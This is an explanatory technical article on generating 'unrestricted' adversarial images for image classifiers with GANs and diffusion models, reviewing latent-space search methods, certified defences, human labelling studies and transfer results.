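# Adversarial images made with generative models, beyond small changes to an existing image

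## What is an adversarial image that is not a small change to an existing one?

An adversarial image is a picture that an image classifier gets wrong and a person gets right. Researchers first described such images in 2013 and have mostly made them by taking a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changing its pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. A second family of methods replaces the photograph with a generative model, a program that has learned from many example pictures to produce new ones, and searches the model's outputs for images that the classifier mislabels. These images need not resemble any particular existing picture.

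### Classifiers, gradients and small perturbations

An image classifier takes a picture, stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one score for each possible label. *SDM* (2026), a paper on testing classifiers, writes this as a function from $d$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1, to $K$ scores, with the label with the highest score as the answer. A last step usually turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1. A photograph of a stop sign might get 0.97 for "stop sign", with the remaining 0.03 spread over the other labels.

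Training adjusts a classifier's internal parameters to lower its loss, a number that is high when the classifier puts little confidence in the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter, and so which direction to move the parameters. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, called the target class.

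Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. They got AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, to label a series of photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it classified none correctly after adversarial changes less than a tenth as strong.

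Later attacks mostly limit the size of the change to a bound $\epsilon$ set in advance, and measure that size with a norm. According to *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), the two common choices are the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, and the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in a single step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and brings the image back within the bound after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put PGD forward as the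 strongest attack that uses gradients alone.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why such tiny changes are enough. Suppose a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. Changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The total shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

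### Why researchers kept the distance small

A small $\epsilon$ hides the change from a viewer. It also lets researchers give the altered image the original's label without asking a person to check it. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a tiny change to an image does not normally alter its class, and later work kept the assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. A researcher can therefore make a million adversarial examples and count the successes without showing any of them to a person.

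The largest $\epsilon$ for which the assumption holds depends on the pictures. For a photograph, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. For handwritten digits, which are close to pure black and white, they used 0.25 and noted that people still read the digits easily.

A norm is a poor measure of how different two images look to people, though. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes many pixel values a great deal, but the photograph looks the same to a viewer. *ScoreAdv* (2025) gives this mismatch as the reason researchers turned to attacks without a norm bound, and Mądry and colleagues had already named better notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for future work. The mismatch also limits defences. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that protection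 against small changes to all the pixels does not protect against small rotations.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign. An attacker using perturbations would deface an existing sign with graffiti or stickers. Another attacker might replace the sign with one manufactured to fool the classifier, using a different font or a smaller size. Drivers would still read it as a stop sign. This second attack isn't defined by a bound on the distance from a photograph of the old sign, so a defence built around such a bound gives no guarantee against it. Researchers still study small perturbations too, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

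### Two definitions

Song and colleagues put the difference into symbols. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people. The oracle $o$ is a function that gives any image in $\mathcal{O}$ the label that people would give it. The classifier $f$ gives a label to every image, realistic or not, and $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of test images inside $\mathcal{O}$. A perturbation-based adversarial example is any member of

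$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T},\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \wedge\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

In words, $x$ is a realistic image within $\epsilon$ of some test image $x'$. The classifier labels $x'$ correctly, people would give both images the same label, and the classifier gives $x$ a different one. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

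$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\},$$

which is to say any realistic image on which the classifier and people disagree.

Every image $x$ in $\mathcal{A}_p$ is also in $\mathcal{A}_u$, because it belongs to $\mathcal{O}$ and satisfies $o(x) \ne f(x)$, which is all that membership of $\mathcal{A}_u$ requires. The reverse does not hold, because the definition of $\mathcal{A}_u$ does not involve $\mathcal{T}$ or $\epsilon$. For example, the newly made stop sign can be in $\mathcal{A}_u$ even if no test image is near it.

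This second definition is so broad that $\mathcal{A}_u$ includes any ordinary photograph the classifier happens to mislabel, even if nobody intended an attack. It excludes pictures that people cannot make out, since they fall outside $\mathcal{O}$. The definition also assumes that people always agree on one label, although real viewers sometimes disagree. Brown and colleagues, who used the same name in the same year, addressed this ambiguity in their proposed contest on telling birds from bicycles. An attack succeeds only if all the human judges agree on what the picture shows and the classifier confidently gives the other answer.

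Some authors define "unrestricted" adversarial examples more narrowly. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires an original image that the classifier labelled correctly, and viewers must rate the altered version as barely more modified than genuine images. This definition excludes pictures made from scratch, including those of Song and colleagues. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), by contrast, describes unrestricted examples as realistic new inputs made from scratch. A success rate for "unrestricted" attacks may therefore refer to altered photographs or to new pictures, so rates can't be compared without checking which kind each one covers.

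### How a generator makes a picture

A generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector $z$, into an image. The latent space is the set of all possible latent vectors. Designers commonly draw each number from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, so values far from 0 are rare. This distribution is called the prior. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, describes an early experiment in which adding and subtracting latent vectors produced images whose content matched the arithmetic. Changing the latent vector can thus change the shape or style of a whole object, which a small change to the pixels cannot do.

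Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN). The word "adversarial" here refers to how the model learns and has nothing to do with adversarial images. A GAN has two networks: a generator $G$, and a discriminator $D$ that receives either a real training image or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. Shirvani repeats the inventors' comparison with counterfeiters and a policeman. Training looks for

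$$\min_G \max_D \ \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where $x$ is a real image and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over many draws. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats this as a zero-sum game, in which one network's gain is the other's loss. In practice the two take turns. Some updates make the discriminator better at sorting real from generated, and then an update changes the generator so that its images get higher ratings. The generator never learns from the training images directly, only from gradients that pass through the discriminator. If the two fall out of step, the generator can collapse and turn many different latent vectors into the same picture.

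A plain GAN gives no control over what the picture shows. A conditional GAN adds control by giving both networks a class label. *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016) introduced the auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN), in which the generator receives a class label $y$ along with the latent vector $z$, and the discriminator has a second output that predicts the class. Both networks are trained to make this prediction correct, while they still compete over whether the discriminator can tell real pictures from generated ones. An attacker can then choose a source class $y$ (the class people are meant to see), draw a latent vector $z$ and generate a picture $g(z, y)$.

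Giving a generator a class label does not guarantee that the picture will show that class. When Odena and colleagues trained AC-GANs on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a separate classifier recognised the intended class in 10.1% of the generated pictures, compared with 81% of real ones at the same resolution. Generators have improved greatly since that work in 2016.

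Later attacks mostly use diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took real images and added Gaussian noise in 1,000 small steps until almost nothing of the picture remained. They trained a network to estimate the noise in an image at any stage. To generate, they ran the sequence backwards from pure noise, each step having the form

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,(x_t - b_t\,\hat{n}(x_t, t)) + \sigma_t w,$$

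where $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $\hat{n}$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $a_t$, $b_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are constants fixed in advance, and $w$ is fresh random noise, which the last step omits. So each step removes some of the estimated noise, adds a little back and hands the result to the next.

A GAN makes an image in a single pass from a latent vector, which is usually much shorter than the list of pixels. The diffusion model of Ho and colleagues starts from noise with as many numbers as the image itself and takes 1,000 steps. An attacker can push the unfinished image towards a different result at each step.

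### What the attacker can see

The gradient attacks above assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) studies a strict version in which the output is only the predicted label.

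A black-box attacker can still use gradients, because adversarial images often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one classifier also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed this between networks with different designs and between networks trained on separate sets of images. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to a classifier, trained a substitute on the answers, made adversarial examples against the substitute and submitted them to the original classifier. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google in 2016 misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of these examples, respectively.

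However, adversarial examples transfer better to some models than to others. In the same paper's tests on handwritten digits, a decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the adversarial examples, depending on which of five kinds of model they were made against, and a deep neural network misclassified between 1% and 38%. Transfer attacks are also weaker than attacks with direct access to the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier to resist PGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its accuracy was 46% against a white-box attack and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. All these figures come from small perturbations and may not apply to images made from scratch.

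### Without a labelled neighbour

A slightly altered photograph still looks real and keeps the original's known label because the change is small. An image made from scratch has no original, so the method that generates it needs another way to keep it realistic and establish its correct label.

Song and colleagues used a generator both to approximate $\mathcal{O}$ and to supply each image's true class. If the generator were perfect, its outputs would make up all of $\mathcal{O}$ and each $g(z, y)$ would show class $y$. Any $z$ and $y$ for which $f(g(z, y)) \ne y$ would then give an unrestricted adversarial example, so finding one would only require searching the latent space.

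Real generators sometimes produce an image of the wrong thing, or of nothing recognisable. When the classifier's label differs from the requested class $y$, the classifier may have mislabelled a good image, or the generator may have failed to produce $y$ and the classifier may be right. A search for disagreements finds both kinds of error, and may well find generator failures more often than random sampling would. Neither model can be used to tell the two apart, so Song and colleagues paid crowd workers to label their images, and Brown and colleagues' contest required human judges for every attack.

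## How does a search through latent space find a misclassified image?

The most direct way to search a latent space is to try many latent vectors, pass the resulting images to the classifier and keep one it misclassifies. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) searched this way near the latent vector of a real image. Song and colleagues (2018) instead started from random noise and used the attacked classifier's gradient to decide where to move.

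### Random search around a real image

Zhao and colleagues wanted to find how an image must change for a classifier to change its answer, allowing only changes that leave the image looking natural. They illustrate the idea with data points that lie on a curve and a classifier that divides the plane with a horizontal line. The shortest way across the line from a point below it is straight up, but that leads off the curve, where no data occur. A search for a natural point above the line has to follow the curve until it crosses. For images, the generator's outputs take the place of the curve, and the search moves along it by changing the latent vector.

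A generator only runs from latent vectors to images, so starting from a real image requires a way back. Zhao and colleagues trained a GAN on unlabelled images and then trained a second network, the inverter $I$, to turn an image into a latent vector. The inverter's training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|z - I(G(z))\|,$$

with $\lambda = 1$ for images. The first term is small if a real image $x$ survives the trip to a latent vector and back. The second is small if a latent vector $z$ survives the trip in the opposite order, which keeps the inverter's outputs close to the Gaussian distribution that the generator learned to work with. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, note that the generator's training finishes before the inverter's begins, so the inverter adapts to a generator that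 no longer changes.

With both networks in place, Zhao and colleagues define the adversarial image for $x$ as

$$x^* = G(z^*), \quad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \ \text{ subject to } \ f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x).$$

$z^*$ is the latent vector closest to that of $x$ whose image the classifier labels differently from $x$. This condition doesn't involve the true label of either image.

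Zhao and colleagues give two procedures for finding $z^*$. The first, iterative stochastic search, draws $N$ random vectors at distances between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$ from $I(x)$, starting at $r = 0$. It generates an image from each vector and submits the images to the classifier. If all of them get the same label as $x$, the search raises $r$ by $\Delta r$ and draws again. Otherwise it returns the closest vector whose image got a different label. For images, Zhao and colleagues used $N = 5{,}000$ and $\Delta r = 0.01$. The adversarial images they found for one digit classifier lay at an average distance of 1.61. With these settings, the search would have to submit roughly 800,000 images to find a single adversarial image at that distance.

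Hybrid shrinking search works inwards from a wide range of distances, zero to a preset upper limit, and first draws $N$ vectors from the whole range. If any of them changes the label, the distance of the closest one becomes the new upper limit. If none does, the search drops the inner half of the range and samples the outer half more densely. Once the range is narrower than $\Delta r$, the search samples thin shells just inside the best distance so far, and it stops after a set number of consecutive shells produce nothing closer. Zhao and colleagues measured a fourfold speed-up over the outward search, with similar results. Both procedures sample randomly and may miss a closer vector, so the distance they return is an upper bound on the true minimum.

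Neither procedure uses gradients. The attacker needs only the predicted label, so the attack is black-box and works even on classifiers that have no gradient. Zhao and colleagues tried it on a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Their forest had five trees and correctly classified 90.45% of the test images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They compared it with LeNet, an early convolutional network that classified 98.71% correctly. Each latent vector had 64 numbers.

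In one case, the search dimmed the vertical stroke of a 5, and LeNet then classified the digit as a 3. Across 100 test images, the average latent distance was 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet, and the distance was larger for LeNet on 78% of the images. Among 80 classifiers that differed in size and training, the more accurate ones tended to have larger distances. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed the distance as a way to compare classifiers without labelled data.

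They also applied the method to colour photographs of churches and towers, 64 by 64 pixels, with latent vectors of 128 numbers. The classifier had a test accuracy of only 71.3%. To change its label from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened a roof, narrowed the buildings or changed a tree into a tower. In the opposite direction, it changed a woman in a photograph of the Eiffel Tower into a building and made the tower narrower. Some of these pictures may not be adversarial, because "tower" is a reasonable label for a picture in which a tree has become a tower.

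Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a large change can move an image into another class, and say they saw this in some cases. Their pilot study with people used 20 digits and collected 13 responses to each question. People judged the adversarial digits made to fool the forest to look handwritten 88% of the time, compared with 71% for those made to fool LeNet. In 87% of comparisons, they said the forest's digits were closer to the originals. In a separate comparison, they found the changes more natural than those of FGSM 78% of the time. None of these questions asked which digit the picture showed, so the study doesn't establish how often the changes moved an image into another class.

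### Following the gradient from random noise

Song and colleagues dropped both the real image and the inverter. They first trained an AC-GAN, a type of GAN that takes a class label, on all the images they had, including the test images, reasoning that an attacker can collect many pictures. The classifiers they attacked had learned only from the training images. In their released code, the user trains the generator in a separate first step, then names a classifier to attack.

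The attacker picks a source class $y_{\text{source}}$ that people should see in the image and a target class $y_{\text{target}}$ that the classifier should output. The search then runs as follows.

1. Draw starting noise $z^0$ from a standard Gaussian and set $z = z^0$.
2. Generate the image $g(z, y_{\text{source}})$ and compute a loss $\mathcal{L}$ from it.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ and take a step against it, $z \leftarrow z - \alpha\, \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial z$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size. Go back to step 2 until $T$ steps are complete.
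4. Generate an image from the final $z$ and submit it to the classifier. If the label is $y_{\text{target}}$, keep the image. If not, discard $z$ and return to step 1 with new starting noise.

The gradient in step 3 passes through both the classifier and the generator. The classifier's part gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, as in an attack on pixels, and the generator's part gives the effect of each latent number on each pixel. The chain rule combines them to give the effect of each latent number on the loss, which shows how to change the latent vector. Both networks stay fixed, and the attacker needs white-box access to the classifier.

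The loss has three parts, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are fixed in advance. The first part rewards fooling the attacked classifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})).$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's confidence that image $x$ belongs to class $y$. This term falls from about 4.6 at 1% confidence in the target class to about 0.1 at 90%. For an untargeted attack, Song and colleagues suggest replacing this term with $-\max_{y \ne y_{\text{source}}} \log f(y \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$, which pushes the search towards whichever wrong class is currently most likely.

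The second part penalises moving away from the starting noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\},$$

where $m$ is the length of the latent vector. Each latent number can move by up to $\epsilon$ at no cost, and beyond that the penalty grows in proportion to the distance. Song and colleagues added this term for variety, because without it the search might end at the same picture for a given class every time. Anyone who reimplements the method should use this formula, since the printed pseudocode has $|z_i - z_i|$, which is always zero.

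The third part is meant to keep the image in the source class:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})).$$

Here $c$ is the auxiliary classifier, the part of the AC-GAN trained to predict an image's class. This term can help only if $c$ still assigns the source class to images that the attacked classifier misclassifies. Song and colleagues hypothesised that the two classifiers' predictions are relatively uncorrelated.

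To explain why the search succeeds, they apply Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about pixels to the latent vector. If the generator always produces a good image of the requested class, and the classifier's score is roughly a weighted sum of the $m$ latent numbers, with weights around 1 in size, then changing each number by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by about $\epsilon m$. But latent vectors are usually much shorter than the list of pixels, so to produce the same shift, each latent number has to change more or have a larger weight.

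### A variant with added noise, and the settings

Song and colleagues also tried a version that combines the latent search with a small perturbation. The image becomes

$$g(z, y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is a second list of numbers, one per pixel value, that the search adjusts together with $z$. Because $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$.

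Ordinary perturbation attacks are a special case of this version. If a list of test images replaces the generator, $z$ becomes an image's position on the list. An infinite $\lambda_1$ then keeps $z$ fixed, and with $\lambda_2 = 0$ the search can adjust only the added noise, much as FGSM and PGD do.

Besides MNIST, Song and colleagues used SVHN, which consists of house numbers from Google Street View, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that they divided into female and male. They chose these three datasets because crowd workers find digits and gender easier to label than classes such as those in CIFAR-10.

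On MNIST they attacked three existing classifiers, all built to resist small perturbations. Mądry and colleagues had trained one of them on PGD examples. The other two have certified defences, meaning that their designers can prove a limit on the damage from small perturbations. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe one in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, and Kolter and Wong developed the other. For SVHN and CelebA, Song and colleagues trained their own classifiers on PGD examples, using the common ResNet design. They list these settings:

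| Images | Attacked classifier | Attack | $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$ | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | $\epsilon$ | $\alpha$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mądry and colleagues | targeted | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 500 |
| MNIST | Mądry and colleagues | targeted | 0.3 | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 500 |
| MNIST | Raghunathan and colleagues | untargeted | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| MNIST | Kolter and Wong | untargeted | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
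| SVHN | ResNet | targeted | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 200 |
| SVHN | ResNet | targeted | 0.03 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 300 |
| CelebA, target "male" | ResNet | targeted | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 200 |
| CelebA, target "male" | ResNet | targeted | 0.03 | 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 200 |
| CelebA, target "female" | ResNet | targeted | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 |
| CelebA, target "female" | ResNet | targeted | 0.03 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 |

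The weight $\lambda_2$ is zero in every MNIST run, so the auxiliary classifier had no influence on these searches, including all those against certified defences. To keep a digit in its source class, the searches relied on the generator's class label and on staying close to the starting noise. The step size and $\epsilon$ each vary by a factor of 100 across the runs in the table.

### What the certificates promise

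Raghunathan and colleagues worked with networks that have a single hidden layer. Let $h(x)$ be the network's score for a wrong class minus its score for the right class, so that the network errs when $h(x)$ is positive. If an attacker may change each pixel of $x$ by at most $\epsilon$, the altered image $\tilde x$ satisfies

$$h(\tilde x) \le h(x) + \epsilon \max_{x'} \|\nabla h(x')\|_1,$$

where $x'$ ranges over all the images the attacker is allowed to reach and $\|\nabla h(x')\|_1$ adds up the absolute sizes of the gradient's entries. The maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so Raghunathan and colleagues compute a number that is certain to be at least as large. If the right-hand side is still negative with that number, for every wrong class, then no allowed change can fool the network on $x$.

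Raghunathan and colleagues proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can raise their MNIST network's test error above 35%. Its error without an attack was 4.2%. Kolter and Wong proved a much lower limit, which Song and colleagues report as 5.8% for the same size of change.

### 1,000 images of each digit

Song and colleagues generated 1,000 untargeted adversarial images per digit, without added noise, against each of the two certified networks. They then paid five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label each image as one of the ten digits or as "N/A" if it looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. The majority vote became the image's label. In a trial on real MNIST images, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels.

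The workers saw the source class in 86.6% of the images made against Raghunathan and colleagues' network and in 88.8% of those made against Kolter and Wong's. The rates for the digit 1 were much lower, at 48.3% and 57.3%, while those for the other nine digits ranged from 80.8% to 96.8%. About half of the images intended as adversarial 1s therefore did not look like a 1 to most of the workers, so classifying them as another digit may not have been a mistake.

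Song and colleagues call these percentages success rates and print them beside the certified limits of 35.0% and 5.8%, but the two measure different things. The search restarts until the classifier gives a wrong label, so the network had already misclassified every image the workers saw. The percentages are the share of those images that people still recognised, which is label validity, and they do not depend on how often the search succeeds. The certified limits are shares of all test images, including those on which every attack fails.

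The certificates would hold even if label validity were 100%. A certificate depends on a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may do. Here the attacker may only change each pixel of a given test image by up to 0.1. To refute the certificate, someone would have to exceed the certified error rate using only images within that limit. Song and colleagues' images don't start from test images, so the proof doesn't cover them. Song and colleagues say that their result does not mean the original defence is broken, but a reviewer of their paper for the 2018 NeurIPS conference still called the comparison "somewhat misleading" and asked for a more explicit warning that it was not a fair test of these defences. The experiment does show that a network can have a valid certificate and still mislabel many recognisable digits outside the region that the certificate covers.

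### Can people tell the images apart?

An attacker who only wants to fool a certified network could perturb test images by more than the certified amount. Song and colleagues also tried this, running PGD for 100 steps with $\epsilon = 0.31$ against Raghunathan and colleagues' network and $\epsilon = 0.2$ against Kolter and Wong's. The success rates were 86.0% and 83.5%. They chose these values of $\epsilon$ to bring the rates close to those of their own method, although PGD's rate is based on how often the classifier was fooled and theirs on how often the digit was recognised.

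Workers then saw an adversarial image next to a randomly chosen real one and had to say which was synthetic. They spotted the generated images less often than the perturbed ones, but still more often than the 50% expected from guessing. For the first network, they picked out the generated images 76.8% of the time and the perturbed ones 92.9% of the time. For the second, the figures were 78.2% and 87.6%.

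The comparison may also be biased toward the generator. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper pointed out that MNIST digits stand on a plain background, where a large perturbation appears as obvious fuzz even if the digit itself looks like ordinary handwriting. The reviewer suggested repeating the test on richer images, such as those in CIFAR, and thought the generated digits looked distorted too.

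### Targeted attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

Song and colleagues made targeted attacks on the networks trained on PGD examples, with 100 images for each combination of source and target class. The next table gives the share of images that workers assigned to the source class. It also gives the success rate of PGD on the same classifier, which indicates how well the classifier resists small perturbations.

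| Images | Accuracy on real images | PGD success | Latent search | Latent search with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Again, the columns measure different things. PGD only had to produce any wrong label within a fixed distance of a real image, and its figure counts the attack's failures. The targeted search uses the restart loop, so the last two columns again show the share of already successful images that people recognised. The added noise had no consistent effect. It raised the figure by 7.4 points on SVHN, lowered it by 4.4 points on CelebA and barely changed it on MNIST.

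A majority of five workers is a fairly lenient standard. All five agreed on a label for 40% to 55% of the generated images, depending on the dataset. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest rule that requires every judge to agree, which would exclude around half of the images.

### Transfer to other classifiers

Song and colleagues tested whether the images fool classifiers other than the one they were made for. They took the images aimed at Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, removed those that workers had rejected, and gave the rest to five other classifiers. The figures are accuracies, so a low number means the attack worked.

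| Classifier | Real images | Generated images | Generated images with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, trained on PGD examples (attacked) | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Same design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, trained on PGD examples | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
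| Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Song and colleagues call this moderate transferability, but without added noise it is weak for three of the five networks. A network with the same design as the attacked one, but ordinary training, classified 95.1% of the images correctly. This suggests that most of the images exploit weaknesses specific to the attacked network, and that their digits are clear enough for other networks to recognize.

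With added noise, the images transfer better to four of the five classifiers, and the accuracy of Kolter and Wong's classifier is 35.2 points lower than on real images. The noise can change each pixel by up to 0.3, more than the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used for handwritten digits, so some of the improvement may come from the noise alone. Song and colleagues did not test the same amount of noise on real digits in this comparison, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the noise.

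### How often a search succeeds

None of these results include the share of searches that end in a misclassified image. *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) comes closer, because it uses the latent search as a baseline for its own method. The searches, limited to 200 steps each, attacked four network designs on MNIST, each with ordinary training and with three kinds of adversarial training. Success rates ranged from 43.6% to 87.8% across the sixteen classifiers. On CelebA, they ranged from 81.6% to 99.2%. The paper describes no human labelling for these figures, which apparently count every image the classifier mislabelled, whatever the image showed. Measuring how often a search produces a true adversarial image would require both the success rate and the label validity for the same set of searches, and neither paper reports both.

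Their results support the claim that training on PGD examples gives little protection against this kind of search. For one network design, such training cut PGD's success rate from 100% to 5.9%, while the latent search's success rate rose from 82.0% to 84.6%. Two other designs showed the same pattern. In the fourth, a network without convolutional layers, the latent search's success rate fell from 67.7% to 44.5%, even though PGD still succeeded 81.1% of the time.

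The search was also slow. Wang and colleagues needed at least 2.5 minutes to make 1,000 adversarial digits with it, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD, because one image can take several searches, each with many passes through the generator and the classifier. They also objected that every search remains tied to the noise it starts from.

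## Why do these searches end near the noise they start from?

Wang and colleagues object that Song and colleagues' latent search is "still constrained by the input noise". The loss penalises distance from the starting noise, but results would often stay close even if an attacker removed that penalty. Gradient steps follow the local slope and weaken once the classifier is fooled. In a latent space with many dimensions, there is also usually a misclassified image near the starting point.

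Wang and colleagues also add a hard limit when they describe the earlier work, requiring an unrestricted adversarial example to come from a latent vector within $\epsilon$ of another one. Neither Song and colleagues' own definition nor their search has this limit.

### How far the penalty lets a search move

In the MNIST attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network, each latent number can move up to 0.1 from its starting value without penalty. The penalty is the average movement beyond that limit, multiplied by 50. The auxiliary classifier has a weight of zero, so the penalty is balanced only against the term that rewards fooling the attacked network, which is minus the logarithm of that network's confidence in the target class.

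Suppose that confidence starts at 0.001. Raising it to 1 lowers the fooling term by $-\log 0.001 \approx 6.9$, and no search from that start can gain more. If every latent number moves by the same amount $\delta$, the penalty is $50(\delta - 0.1)$, so the gain and the penalty cancel when

$$50(\delta - 0.1) = 6.9, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \approx 0.24.$$

Any larger move of this kind raises the total loss above its starting value, even if it fools the classifier completely. The result doesn't depend on the length of the latent vector.

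Two independent draws from the prior differ by $2/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13$ per latent number on average. Moving from one to the other would incur a penalty of about 51.5, more than seven times the possible gain. A search that starts at a much lower confidence can move further. At a starting confidence of $10^{-10}$, for example, the gain is 23 and $\delta$ rises to 0.56, about half the average difference between two draws.

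The settings in the other runs allow less movement. Ignoring the auxiliary classifier, every latent number could move by about 0.17 for the same gain of 6.9 in the attacks on certified networks, 0.08 on SVHN, and 0.07 on CelebA when the target is "male".

These figures describe moves that are spread evenly, and the penalty restricts large changes in a few numbers much less. Song and colleagues don't state the length of their latent vector, so this example assumes 128. Moving a single latent number by 3 then adds $\frac{50}{128} \times 2.9 \approx 1.1$ to the penalty, although a change of that size could take the number from one end of its usual range to the middle or beyond. Six such moves add 6.8 and shift the vector by a Euclidean distance of 7.3. Moving every number by 0.24 adds about the same penalty but shifts the vector by only 2.7. For a similar penalty, one number could even move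 by almost 18, which would take it far outside the range of values used to train the generator.

This calculation shows which moves lower the loss, but an actual run won't settle exactly at the balance point. With the printed step size of 1 and 128 latent numbers, any number that has passed the allowance moves back by 0.39 in a single step, more than the 0.24 it could move while still lowering the loss.

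### Where the gradient steps stop

Even without the penalty, the search would tend to enter a nearby region with the target label, because each step goes in the direction that raises the target class's confidence fastest. That direction depends only on the slope at the current position, which gives no information about better regions elsewhere in the latent space.

The gradient also shrinks once the classifier predicts the target class. If $p$ is the confidence in the target class, the gradient of $-\log p$ with respect to the classifier's score for that class has size $1 - p$. It falls from almost 1 at the start, where $p = 0.001$, to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the steps become about a hundred times smaller if everything else stays equal.

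Some searches stop even sooner. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, run PGD on latent vectors and end each run as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label. Each result therefore lies just across the first boundary the search reaches.

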